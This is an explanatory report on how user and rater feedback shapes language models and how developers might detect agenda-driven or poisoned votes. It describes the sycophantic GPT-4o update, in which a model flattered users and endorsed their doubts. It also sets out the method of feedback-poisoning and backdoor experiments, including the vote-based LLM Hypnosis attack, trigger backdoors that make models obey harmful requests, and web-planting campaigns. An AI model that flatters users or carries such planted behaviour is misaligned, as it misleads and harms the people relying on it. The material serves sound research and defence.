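# Detecting and excluding agenda-driven feedback when training AI models

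## How feedback changes a model, and when leaving some out is justified

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train them further so that their answers suit users. One of the main sources of data for this training is feedback, meaning a person's judgement of an answer, given as a thumbs up or down, a score, or a choice between two answers. The people who give feedback, known as raters, include ordinary users and paid annotators.

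Some raters vote to push a cause. They may mark down every favourable answer about a politician, or praise any answer that recommends a certain treatment. Experiments show that even a few users can shift a model this way, so developers have a reason to find such votes and leave them out of training. They usually do this using metadata, which is information about a vote other than its content, such as its time and topic, the device, and the rater's past votes. But the metadata from a person with an unpopular opinion can look much like a saboteur's, so a developer who removes saboteurs may remove that person too. Chatbot users have no way of noticing that their votes no longer count.

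### From a click to a new model

When a user dislikes a chatbot's answer about the side effects of a vaccine and presses the thumbs-down button, the company stores much more than the vote. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs up or down may bring the entire conversation into training, even when the user has opted out. Similarly, under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company keeps the whole related Claude conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The commercial version of that page applies the same exception to business customers, whose chats Anthropic does not train on by default, though an organisation can switch the button off. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a user who has turned off activity-saving but sends feedback also shares the last 24 hours of chats. All three companies thus treat feedback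 as a form of consent, so chats that would otherwise be kept out of training can still enter it when a user votes.

The record also includes metadata, at least at first. Google says it collects Gemini users' device type, operating system, identifiers and rough location, among other data. It keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years but disconnects it from the user's account. Anthropic removes the link to the user ID before it uses the feedback, and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. These rules protect privacy, but they also make agenda-driven voting harder to detect, because its clearest sign is a long run of similar votes from one account. To find such runs, a company that removes the link early must either look for them first or keep a pseudonymous label on each vote. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes such a step in its help pages.

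The developer turns the stored records into preference data, which are judgements in a form that a model can train on. Paid raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so each record holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A thumbs-down rates only one answer, so the developer can either store that answer with the label 0 (a thumbs-up gets 1) or generate a second answer and treat it as the better of the two.

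In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the next step is to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a conversation with an answer and returns a number predicting how well people would rate it. For comparisons the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. With single thumbs, the reward model estimates the probability of a thumbs-up directly. The chatbot then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot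 itself, so that the preferred answer in each pair gains probability relative to the rejected one.

This calculation doesn't account for who voted, so a thousand votes from one person with an agenda change the scores as much as the same votes from a thousand people. Nearly every answer from a live chatbot is unique, so a rated answer usually has only one rater, and no majority can outvote a strange rating.

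Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe the whole process for one live product, Meta's AI chatbot, from collecting user feedback to testing the retrained model. They used the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer, which about 0.1% of messages receive. They assembled a million examples from production traffic and raised the share with hearts to 10%. An answer without a heart was scored 0, so the lack of a reaction counted against it. They trained a reward model on these examples and combined it with two others, for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), giving the hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one. The chatbot's tone became bubbly. It also said goodbye more often, because users tend to leave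 a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. At the higher weight, the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

Because hearts are scarce, each one has more influence on the reward model. If a million examples contain 100,000 hearts, a campaign that produced a thousand of them would supply 1% of the model's evidence about what users love, and a far larger share on a narrow topic. Han and colleagues at Meta noticed that their reward model gave proper refusals low scores, since few people reward a chatbot for declining a request. They tried to filter out the offending examples with a safety classifier, but this helped very little. They kept the data, including adversarial examples, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect.

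### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A counterweight of that sort failed at OpenAI in the best-known case of a model going wrong after its developer gave user votes a larger role. On Thursday 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind most ChatGPT conversations, and it finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

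OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety, and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights affect the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

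User feedback had helped make the model sycophantic, and OpenAI also relied on it when deciding whether to release the model. Before a launch, the company gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users liked the April version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users, a decision it later called wrong.

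OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the votes, and the same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not mention any campaign. The votes most likely came from people who enjoyed agreeable answers, in which case a filter for bad-faith raters would have kept nearly all of them. Rather than remove raters, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and treat flaws in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

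### What ordinary feedback is worth

Later research suggests that votes get too much blame for sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented model families on three benchmarks at each saved stage of their training. Before any preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These results are less informative about GPT-4o, because the three families learned from fixed, published datasets, whereas OpenAI added votes from a product in daily use. Still, a developer who cleaned up the votes but not the example answers would probably reduce sycophancy less than they hoped.

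Raters in public preference datasets tend to slightly favour answers that validate the user, but the size of this preference varies by dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far the answers in three such datasets validated the user. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, the preferred answer was the more validating one 35.5% of the time and the less validating one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. When a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Arena voters favoured the validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute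 such differences partly to who votes and what the site asks of them. If so, developers have no universal pattern of normal voting that they can use to identify a rater as deviant.

Feedback is also noisy. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied remarks people make during chats, from "Great job!" to a request to label the axis of a plot. Praise was rare, and the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. Reading these prompts, the researchers found that users tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests, and that in one of the two chat logs some users gave praise to coax a model into harmful tasks. A developer who rewarded all praised answers would also reward compliance with such requests. Using the content of complaints to produce better training answers improved results on a test of short questions, but not on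 a test of longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the problem was how researchers measured the benefit. They had models revise flawed answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge comparing the two revisions chose it in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. These figures are uncertain because the automatic check on whether a problem was fixed agreed poorly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On answers with deliberately planted errors, agreement was much better,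 at 0.81, and the complaint raised the small model's share of problems fixed from 42.7% to 77.9%.

Ordinary feedback contains a good deal of information when users write out what is wrong, and less when they only give a thumbs up or down. Much of that information applies only to the person who gave it. A model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used for screening classified 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. Their example of feedback that does not is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A developer would be right to leave that complaint out when training a model for everybody, and doing so would not imply that the user was insincere.

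### Sincerity and coordination

When developers suspect an agenda, they face the question of whether the vote is sincere, meaning that it reflects what the rater thinks of the answer, and the question of whether the rater acted alone or followed a plan shared with others. These two questions are easy to confuse.

Suppose a retired nurse believes that official advice on vaccines is wrong and votes down every answer on the subject. Her votes are sincere, and nobody asked her to cast them. The log shows an account that votes down nearly every answer on one topic. Her votes can affect the model because the reward model learns to give lower scores to whatever those answers had in common, perhaps a plain statement of the medical consensus. A vaguer answer then scores higher by comparison.

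A man with a grudge against his former employer leaves the same kind of record when he votes down answers about the firm's products that he knows are correct. He also acts alone, but his votes are manipulation because they misstate his own judgement. One person can also manipulate feedback by casting honest votes from fifty accounts. Each vote reports a real opinion, but the total is false because it counts one person as fifty.

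Organised groups can be sincere too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users attached to the older model protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), who analysed 1,482 of their posts on X, recounts that within days OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the feedback and brought the model back as a legacy option. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and the movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) presented the protesters as a "global coalition" with a formal campaign. There is little reason to doubt that they meant what they wrote. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took the liking for GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing two later models. The evidence concerns public posts, and nothing shows that members coordinated their ratings of the model's answers. If they had agreed to vote down every GPT-5 answer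 that struck them as cold, their votes would have been both coordinated and sincere. The campaign would have become manipulation if they had also voted down answers they thought were fine in order to punish the company.

The remaining combination, coordinated and insincere feedback, is what most people picture when they hear of rigged votes. For example, a seller might pay two hundred people to vote down any answer that mentions a product recall, whatever they think of the answer.

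Metadata is much better at revealing coordination than insincerity. Bursts of votes within an hour, shared devices and copied comments all point to a common plan or to one person with many accounts, but they don't show what anyone believes. A sincere rater and a rater with a grudge against a company will both approve answers slanted their way, so even testing whether their votes respond to content may not separate them. It might help to include an answer on the same topic that nobody disputes, such as the address of the company's head office. A rater who votes that down too is no longer judging answers on their merits, though one who approves it could still be lying about the others.

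### Three accounts of what raters are for

Which of these people a developer may leave out depends on why it asked for votes. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible reasons in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. He writes about recruited annotators, but most of the argument also applies to users.

In the model Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for the system's designers, who cannot judge every case themselves. He finds this model in OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they counted it against prospective annotators if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Designers have no reason to defer to a rater they think is wrong, so they may overrule raters freely and exclude feedback without finding bad faith. The company can exclude both the nurse's votes and the bought ones because they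 do not match what it wants.

On the evidence model, raters are like witnesses, and a developer may drop only the unreliable ones. Who counts as unreliable depends on the question. If it is whether a medication dose is correct, Coyne allows designers to choose raters for their expertise and even to exclude those who lack it. If the nurse's votes on vaccines failed a check against known facts, a developer would be justified in discounting them and keeping her votes on other subjects. If the question is what a community finds offensive, each member is a source on his or her own view, so dropping dissenters misrepresents the community. The man with a grudge is unreliable on either question, provided that someone can show he is lying. Coordinated votes deserve less weight, because the usual argument for trusting large numbers of judges, Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes that they judge independently.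 Two hundred people following one plan are much weaker evidence than two hundred separate opinions, but coordination alone does not justify ignoring them.

Under the authority model, raters represent the public as a "mini-legislature", in Coyne's phrase. Their votes bind the designers because of who the raters are, whether or not the designers think the votes are correct. Coyne argues that it makes little sense to treat people as legitimate stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing. The nurse therefore keeps her vote, and so would the members of #Keep4o. Coyne doesn't take the analogy this far, but legislators also form parties and vote tactically without losing their seats, so neither coordination nor some insincerity is an obvious ground for excluding raters. Buying votes and holding fifty seats under fifty names are grounds for exclusion. Coyne also requires that a rater's view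 of what is harmful be at least a reasonable view of harmfulness, and not of something else.

Ordinary users fit this last model poorly. Coyne argues that raters have authority only if they form a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgments. Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down have selected themselves. A developer could therefore discount their votes without wronging any representative, but could not then claim that those votes make the AI model's behaviour legitimate. It would have to recruit a random or representative panel to make that claim.

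Coyne recommends choosing a model for each kind of question and building separate pipelines. Style can go to extension, because a company has some right to decide how its product talks. Factual accuracy goes to evidence, as does offensiveness, where the evidence concerns community standards. He assigns political controversy to authority, even when there is a fact of the matter, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. This makes agendas harder to filter out, because political subjects are an obvious target for campaigns and are also where a developer has the weakest right to drop people for their views. Developers can still exclude political feedback for reasons unrelated to opinion, above all because it comes from a duplicate account. None of the models protects duplicates, since a copied vote gives the designers no new information,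 adds no testimony and represents no additional person.

How a developer describes its filtering also matters. Coyne calls it misattribution when a company's public account of its raters does not match how its pipeline uses them. A developer that presents its model as the product of its users' preferences, while quietly dropping users who disagree with it, is practising extension while advertising authority. Rater filters can remove sincere minority judgements from a dataset even when everyone knows about the filters. When nobody outside the company knows, users also appear to share responsibility for a result the company chose.

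## Experiments on how far a few users can move a language model

How much effort a company should put into finding agenda-driven votes depends on what those votes can do. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026), researchers at MIT and IBM tested an extreme case, in which a single user tries to teach a chatbot something false. The attacker can type prompts and click thumbs up or thumbs down, like anyone with an account, but cannot write the model's answers, edit the training data or choose the training method.

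Such an attacker can only reward or punish answers that the model gives, and the model will rarely produce the desired falsehood unprompted. The researchers therefore put a false statement and a harmless one in the prompt and asked the model to pick one at random. The attacker then votes up the false statement or votes down the harmless one. If the developer trains on these votes, the model becomes more likely to favour the falsehood, even in later conversations where nobody has supplied it.

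The first step worked on a large commercial model and on small ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of 150 attempts, and two open models gave it in 47% and 68% of theirs. The researchers could not train GPT-5 on the resulting votes, so they tested the second step on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

### What 200 votes changed

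In the standard set-up, the model trained on 2,000 feedback records, 10% of which were poisoned, meaning they served the attacker's aim. The researchers first ran an upper-bound version, in which they wrote the training examples themselves and attached the false answer directly to a plain question, which a real user cannot do. In the main runs, each poisoned record held only what a user could have produced: the attacker's prompt, one of the answers it was designed to draw out, and a vote. A script assembled these records, so they did not come from a live chatbot.

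The main training method was Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. One falsehood was that an invented animal lives in the African jungle. Given a choice between statements that the animal does and does not exist, the original model picked the false one 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question. Guessing would give 50%, so at 51% the model had stopped rejecting the claim but had not clearly adopted it.

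The rate rose from 34% to about 81% for false financial news, such as a report that the S&P 500 share index had dropped 9% in a day. The starting rate was high because small models often make things up when asked about such events. In the third test, the attacker promoted code that switches off a security check when it connects to a cryptocurrency exchange. The trained model preferred the insecure version in 53% of two-way choices.

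The results were much weaker when the model answered in its own words, as a chatbot normally does. It wrote the insecure code in 60% of open coding tasks, but it went back to its original knowledge about the invented animal and the financial news, even when 2,000 of 5,000 records were poisoned. False claims appeared only in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned records out of 10,000, in 16% of answers. The researchers suggest that votes can strengthen existing behavior more easily than they can overwrite knowledge.

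They also tried DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. They call its effect comparable to KTO's, but their figures for DPO are far lower, at 11% on the two-way questions and 5% in open answers, measured against the model before training.

A model can learn which answer an attacker prefers and still not write it most of the time. In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO pairs favoured answers hostile to AI. After training, two small models ranked the hostile answer first in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, but when they answered new prompts, the hostility appeared only 30% of the time in one model and 7% in the other. This gives some reason to doubt that a political slant is easier to instil than a false fact. The researchers' explanation of why the code attack worked better implies that it should be, since any chatbot can already write praise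 or criticism of a politician.

### Why general tests miss the change

Throughout these runs, the researchers tested Zephyr on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The model's score stayed at around 60% after the attack with the invented animal and rose by about two points after the attack with false financial news. This stability is to be expected because the poisoned records all concerned one narrow subject, which the exam is unlikely to cover, and the other 90% of records were ordinary feedback. KTO also penalises large departures from the original model, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters.

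A developer comparing exam results before and after would therefore see nothing unusual. To catch the change, someone would have to guess the attacker's subject and ask the model about the right animal, company or politician. OpenAI faced a similar difficulty in April 2025, when it had no specific test for sycophancy. A poisoned model can even score higher on some tests. In the experiment with answers hostile to AI, both models improved on the benchmark that went with the training data. The attack is easier to spot in the voting record, because one account that sends 200 similar prompts and always votes the same way leaves an obvious pattern.

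### Attackers who can edit the data

Most other experiments assume an attacker who can change preference data directly, as a dishonest annotation firm might. The attacker usually adds a trigger phrase that sets off the bad behaviour, and the model acts normally without it. Researchers call this a backdoor.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of the 42,537 pairs in an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests. When they chose pairs at random and added a trigger, they had to poison 4–5% of the data to make 7-billion-parameter models reliably harmful, but only 0.5%, or about 212 pairs, when they chose the most influential ones. To find those pairs, they first had to train a clean copy of the model on the same data. The most influential pairs also differed between models, so an attacker who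 chose them using a different model from the target would lose much of the advantage. Existing methods for detecting anomalous training data failed to identify the poisoned pairs.

A voting campaign doesn't need a secret trigger phrase, since its members want everybody to get the slanted answer. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison far more of the data. Poisoning the most influential 25% of pairs had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50%. But they were trying to make the model harmful on every subject. A campaign about one vaccine or politician probably needs a smaller share, because its goal is much narrower and the name of the vaccine or politician may itself work like a trigger.

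The effect also depends heavily on the model and the subject. For *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one set of tests, they poisoned 3% of the preference pairs so that a trigger would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. Averaged over the four subjects, mentions rose by 82 percentage points in one 14-billion-parameter model and 12 in a 13-billion one, but barely changed in one 9-billion one. In Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, mentions of Trump rose by 47 points but mentions of immigration by less than one. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, and a result for one model and subject is a poor guide to others.

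The effect of poisoning also depends on the training method. In Sanderson, Wang and colleagues' *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the pairs made a small model trained with DPO obey every harmful request that contained the trigger. With RLHF, which uses a separate reward model, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had little effect unless the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusals among the example answers the model learned from earlier. A voter would find it hard to tamper with those answers at OpenAI, which describes its example answers as "written by humans or existing models" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

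### Whether the number or the share counts

In *LLM Hypnosis*, one record in ten was poisoned. Meta's experiment with heart reactions used a million examples, so an attacker would have needed 100,000 of them to reach the same share. If the effect depends on the share of poisoned data, a few users can hardly affect a service of that size, but if it depends on the number of poisoned records, a few hundred votes might be enough however many other people vote.

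The main evidence that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples more than on their share of the training data comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly weakened a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful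 requests.

Neither kind of training uses votes. Souly and colleagues note that earlier poisoning experiments, including those on preference data, did not test different mixtures of clean and poisoned data, so those experiments cannot settle the question. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a 2025 theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker who adds records to a fixed preference dataset may need a large number of them.

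The revised version of *LLM Hypnosis* includes a direct test on votes. With 100 poisoned records about financial news, the model chose the false report significantly more often than before, and it still did so 73% of the time when the researchers added 10,000 ordinary records. The researchers suggest that the poisoned records all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback about other subjects doesn't counteract them. This supports the view that the number of poisoned records matters, but only for KTO and two-way questions, and for a model that chose the false report 34% of the time to begin with. The lowest share tested was also about 1%, whereas a hundred votes among Meta's million examples would be 0.01%.

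The explanation also suggests that a small campaign would have less effect on subjects that many other users vote on. Nobody else votes on an invented animal, so no ordinary feedback contradicts the attacker. On abortion or a presidential candidate, thousands of other users may vote the opposite way, and the campaign would have to outweigh them. A few determined users should therefore have the most influence on obscure subjects, such as a minor company or a local official, which developers are also least likely to have tests for.

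### What carries over to a large service

*LLM Hypnosis* shows that ordinary votes can carry false information and insecure coding habits into a model, but not that a few users could do this to ChatGPT or Gemini. The model was small and its training used only votes, whereas large services combine votes with other signals. Nobody screened the raters. If the 200 poisoned records had come from one account, even a crude limit on votes per account would have removed most of them, though an attacker could spread them over many accounts. The researchers acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate, and they told the major providers about the attack.

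There is no documented case of a campaign changing a deployed chatbot through ratings. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because companies do not publish the ratings they collect and a model altered in this way would still pass general tests. The closest known case is the #Keep4o protest, whose members got GPT-4o restored in 2025 by complaining in public. They did not need to vote in secret because they wanted OpenAI to know their demand.

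Campaigns that plant text on the web for AI systems to read are much better documented. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June 2026, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim for a time. Reddit took no action against the group, which it regards as satire. One man built a website, the Ballot Brief, to influence what chatbots tell people about US elections. In Washington Post tests quoted in Werdmuller's *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (2026), ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%.

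These campaigns need no ratings, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a planted page as soon as it finds it, without further training. Removing dishonest raters would therefore not help, and the developer would have to be more careful about which sites the chatbot relies on. If planted pages also end up in the text that future models first learn from, the finding about 250 documents applies to them more directly than to votes. But Souly and colleagues only made models write gibberish or switch language after a trigger, which is very different from making a model repeat a political claim to everyone who asks.

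## BlenderBot 3: separating helpful users from trolls

People set out to corrupt chatbots years before ChatGPT. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft introduced Tay, an experimental chatbot that posted on Twitter, and some users deliberately taught it to behave badly. Within two days, Peter Lee, the company's head of research, had said he was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

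Meta faced similar users in 2022, when it decided to train a chatbot on its conversations with the public. BlenderBot 3, which had 175 billion parameters, opened on 5 August to adults in the United States. They could give each of its messages a thumbs up or down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share by mid-November. In about a quarter of them, a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages, a sign that the user was being abusive or trying to provoke the bot. BlenderBot is long out of date, but Meta's researchers published a detailed account of how to judge a vote by the voter's record.

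### The SafetyMix test

A filter is hard to test on real votes because nobody knows for certain which voters are lying. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces SafetyMix, a test built from real messages and simulated users. The users are either helpers, who label every message correctly, or trolls, who give careless or malicious labels.

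The messages came from a pool of 30,000 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier study. Half were ordinary, and the other half were deliberately hard to classify, such as hostile remarks without swear words. Each simulated user received about ten messages and labelled them safe or unsafe. The researchers then trained a small language model on 200 of these labels and measured how well it classified 1,000 new messages whose correct labels they knew. Mistakes on safe and unsafe messages counted equally, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

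With helpers alone, the error rate was 4%. Ju and colleagues then made half the users trolls, testing one type at a time. The table shows the error rates with no filter, with their most successful filter (combined removal, explained below), and with a perfect filter that deletes every wrong label.

| Type of troll | What the troll does | No filter | Combined removal | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
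| Standard | Reverses 80% of labels on ordinary messages | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Reverses 80% of labels on hard messages | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Labels 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Marks everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Supplies only hard, unsafe messages and marks them safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

Lazy trolls do less damage than standard ones because a random label is right half the time. Safe and unsafe trolls also get many labels right by accident. Even a perfect filter cannot bring the error rate back to 4%, because deleting the wrong labels leaves the model with fewer examples to learn from.

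### From single labels to whole users

All of Meta's filters start with cross-validation. The researchers split the training labels into several parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeated this until every label had a prediction. If half the users reverse 80% of their labels, 60% of all labels are still correct, so the classifier learns roughly the right pattern and its predictions tend to differ from the trolls' labels.

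The simplest filter, removal by example, deletes each label that differs from the prediction. This reduced the error rate with standard trolls from 31% to 19%. Reversing those labels instead of deleting them gave an error rate of 23%. Neither method accounts for who gave the label, so both treat a user who has been wrong eight times out of ten the same as one who has never been wrong.

Removal by user counts how often each person disagrees with the predictions and deletes all the labels of anyone above a set limit. Its error rate was 23%, slightly worse than removal by example. A standard troll labels one message in five correctly, and the method deletes those labels too. With only about ten labels per person, a few bad predictions can also push a helper over the limit.

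Combined removal deletes everything from the users who disagree most often, then deletes only those labels from the remaining users that differ from the prediction. Its error rate of 12% was the lowest of any filter with standard trolls, and not far above the 8% of a perfect filter.

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which gives each label a score that depends partly on the label itself and partly on the user's record:

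score(x) = αf(x) + (1 − α)g(other examples by the same user)

Here f(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label the user chose. For example, if a user marks a message safe and the classifier gives it a 40% chance of being safe, f(x) is 0.4. The function g is the average of f over the user's other labels, and α sets the weight of f relative to g. The filter deletes labels that score below a threshold.

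Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5, and two users mark the message above as safe. The first user's other labels average 0.9, so her label scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 and is kept. The second user's average is 0.3, so his identical label scores 0.35 and is removed. If he marks a plainly harmless message as safe and f is 0.95, that label scores about 0.63 and is kept. If the first user marks an obvious threat as safe and f is 0.05, her label scores about 0.48 and is removed despite her good record.

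The soft score gave an error rate of 15% with standard trolls. It did no harm when there were no trolls, whereas combined removal raised the error rate from 4% to 5% by deleting helpers' labels. But the soft score caught only 6% of the wrong labels from trolls who marked everything safe.

### How much good feedback the filter removed

Combined removal was less accurate than its 12% error rate suggests. With standard trolls, it deleted 83% of the wrong labels (its recall), but nearly half of the labels it deleted were correct (its precision was 54%).

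Of the 200 training labels, about 80 were wrong. A recall of 83% means the filter deleted about 66 of those, and a precision of 54% means it also deleted about 57 correct labels. The trolls supplied only about 20 correct labels, so at least 37 of the 57 must have come from helpers, who gave 100 labels in total. The filter still helped because it reduced the share of wrong labels in the training data from 40% to about 18%.

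A company with millions of votes might accept that loss if the deleted labels were a random sample of the good ones. SafetyMix cannot show whether they would be, because its helpers never make mistakes or disagree with one another. Real users with unusual but honest opinions are among those most likely to differ from the predictions.

No filter worked against gaslight trolls. The error rate was 21% without filtering, 28% with combined removal and 38% with removal by user, even though removal by user deleted 63% of the wrong labels and no correct ones. Ju and colleagues suspect that the hard messages and the lopsided labels together caused the failure, because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A campaign on an obscure subject, where few other people vote, could create the same conditions.

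### Tests with real users

Ju and colleagues then studied 527 messages that people had written to BlenderBot 3 in 81 real conversations. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response. The researchers tried to identify the bad messages with an existing safety classifier, first using each message's own score and then combining it with the average score of the same user's other messages. The combined score gave better results at various values of α.

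This supports the idea that trolls are repeat offenders, but the test measured what people wrote, not how they voted. Someone who insults a chatbot may still rate its answers honestly. Xu and colleagues found signs of this when they asked crowdworkers to judge the bot's messages. In ordinary conversations, crowdworkers approved of 91.7% of the messages that users had liked and 84.8% of those without a rating. In abusive or provocative conversations, the figures were 80.9% and 76.6%, so likes from these users were less informative, but not worthless. When these users complained that a message was off topic, crowdworkers agreed slightly more often than they did with other users. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback in such conversations may be genuine, so a developer who ignored votes from everyone who swore at the bot would lose many honest ones.

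The researchers also filtered real votes by user. A reward model trained on the 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from BlenderBot 3 users classified messages correctly 80.7% of the time. When they removed users who disagreed too often with the cross-validated predictions, accuracy rose to 82.0%. A model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered votes to those labels raised accuracy to 89.2%.

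The comparison favours the crowdworkers, because the researchers counted a judgement as correct if it matched what three crowdworkers had agreed on. Still, the filter added only 1.3 points. Trolls may have made up a much smaller share of the voters than in SafetyMix, or the filter may have removed too many good votes. Either way, the results suggest that Meta gained much more from paying people to label messages carefully than from removing suspicious users.

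### When the trolls are in the majority

Meta's filters treat agreement with the crowd as evidence of honesty. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) argues that this fails when trolls outnumber helpers and all do the same thing. If 90% of users reverse their labels, the classifier learns the reversed pattern, and the helpers seem to disagree with the crowd. SafetyMix did not cover this case, since trolls never made up more than half of its users. Even on a service with millions of users, a coordinated group might well be a majority on a narrow subject.

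Ilagan's solution comes from the scoring of school essays, where some graders are stricter than others. Several users label each message, and latent class analysis, a statistical method, finds patterns in the labels without using the text of the messages. It assumes that every message belongs to one of two hidden groups, A and B, and that each user has one fixed probability of calling a group A message safe and another for group B. The method starts from an initial guess about which messages belong to each group, estimates each user's probabilities, uses them to reassign the messages, and repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

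In an example from the paper, 70% of messages are in group A. User 1 calls 91% of the messages in A safe, but only 14% of those in B. User 2 does roughly the opposite, calling 35% of A and 73% of B safe. Suppose that user 1 calls a new message safe. The probability that it belongs to A is then

(0.7 × 0.91) / (0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.14) ≈ 94%

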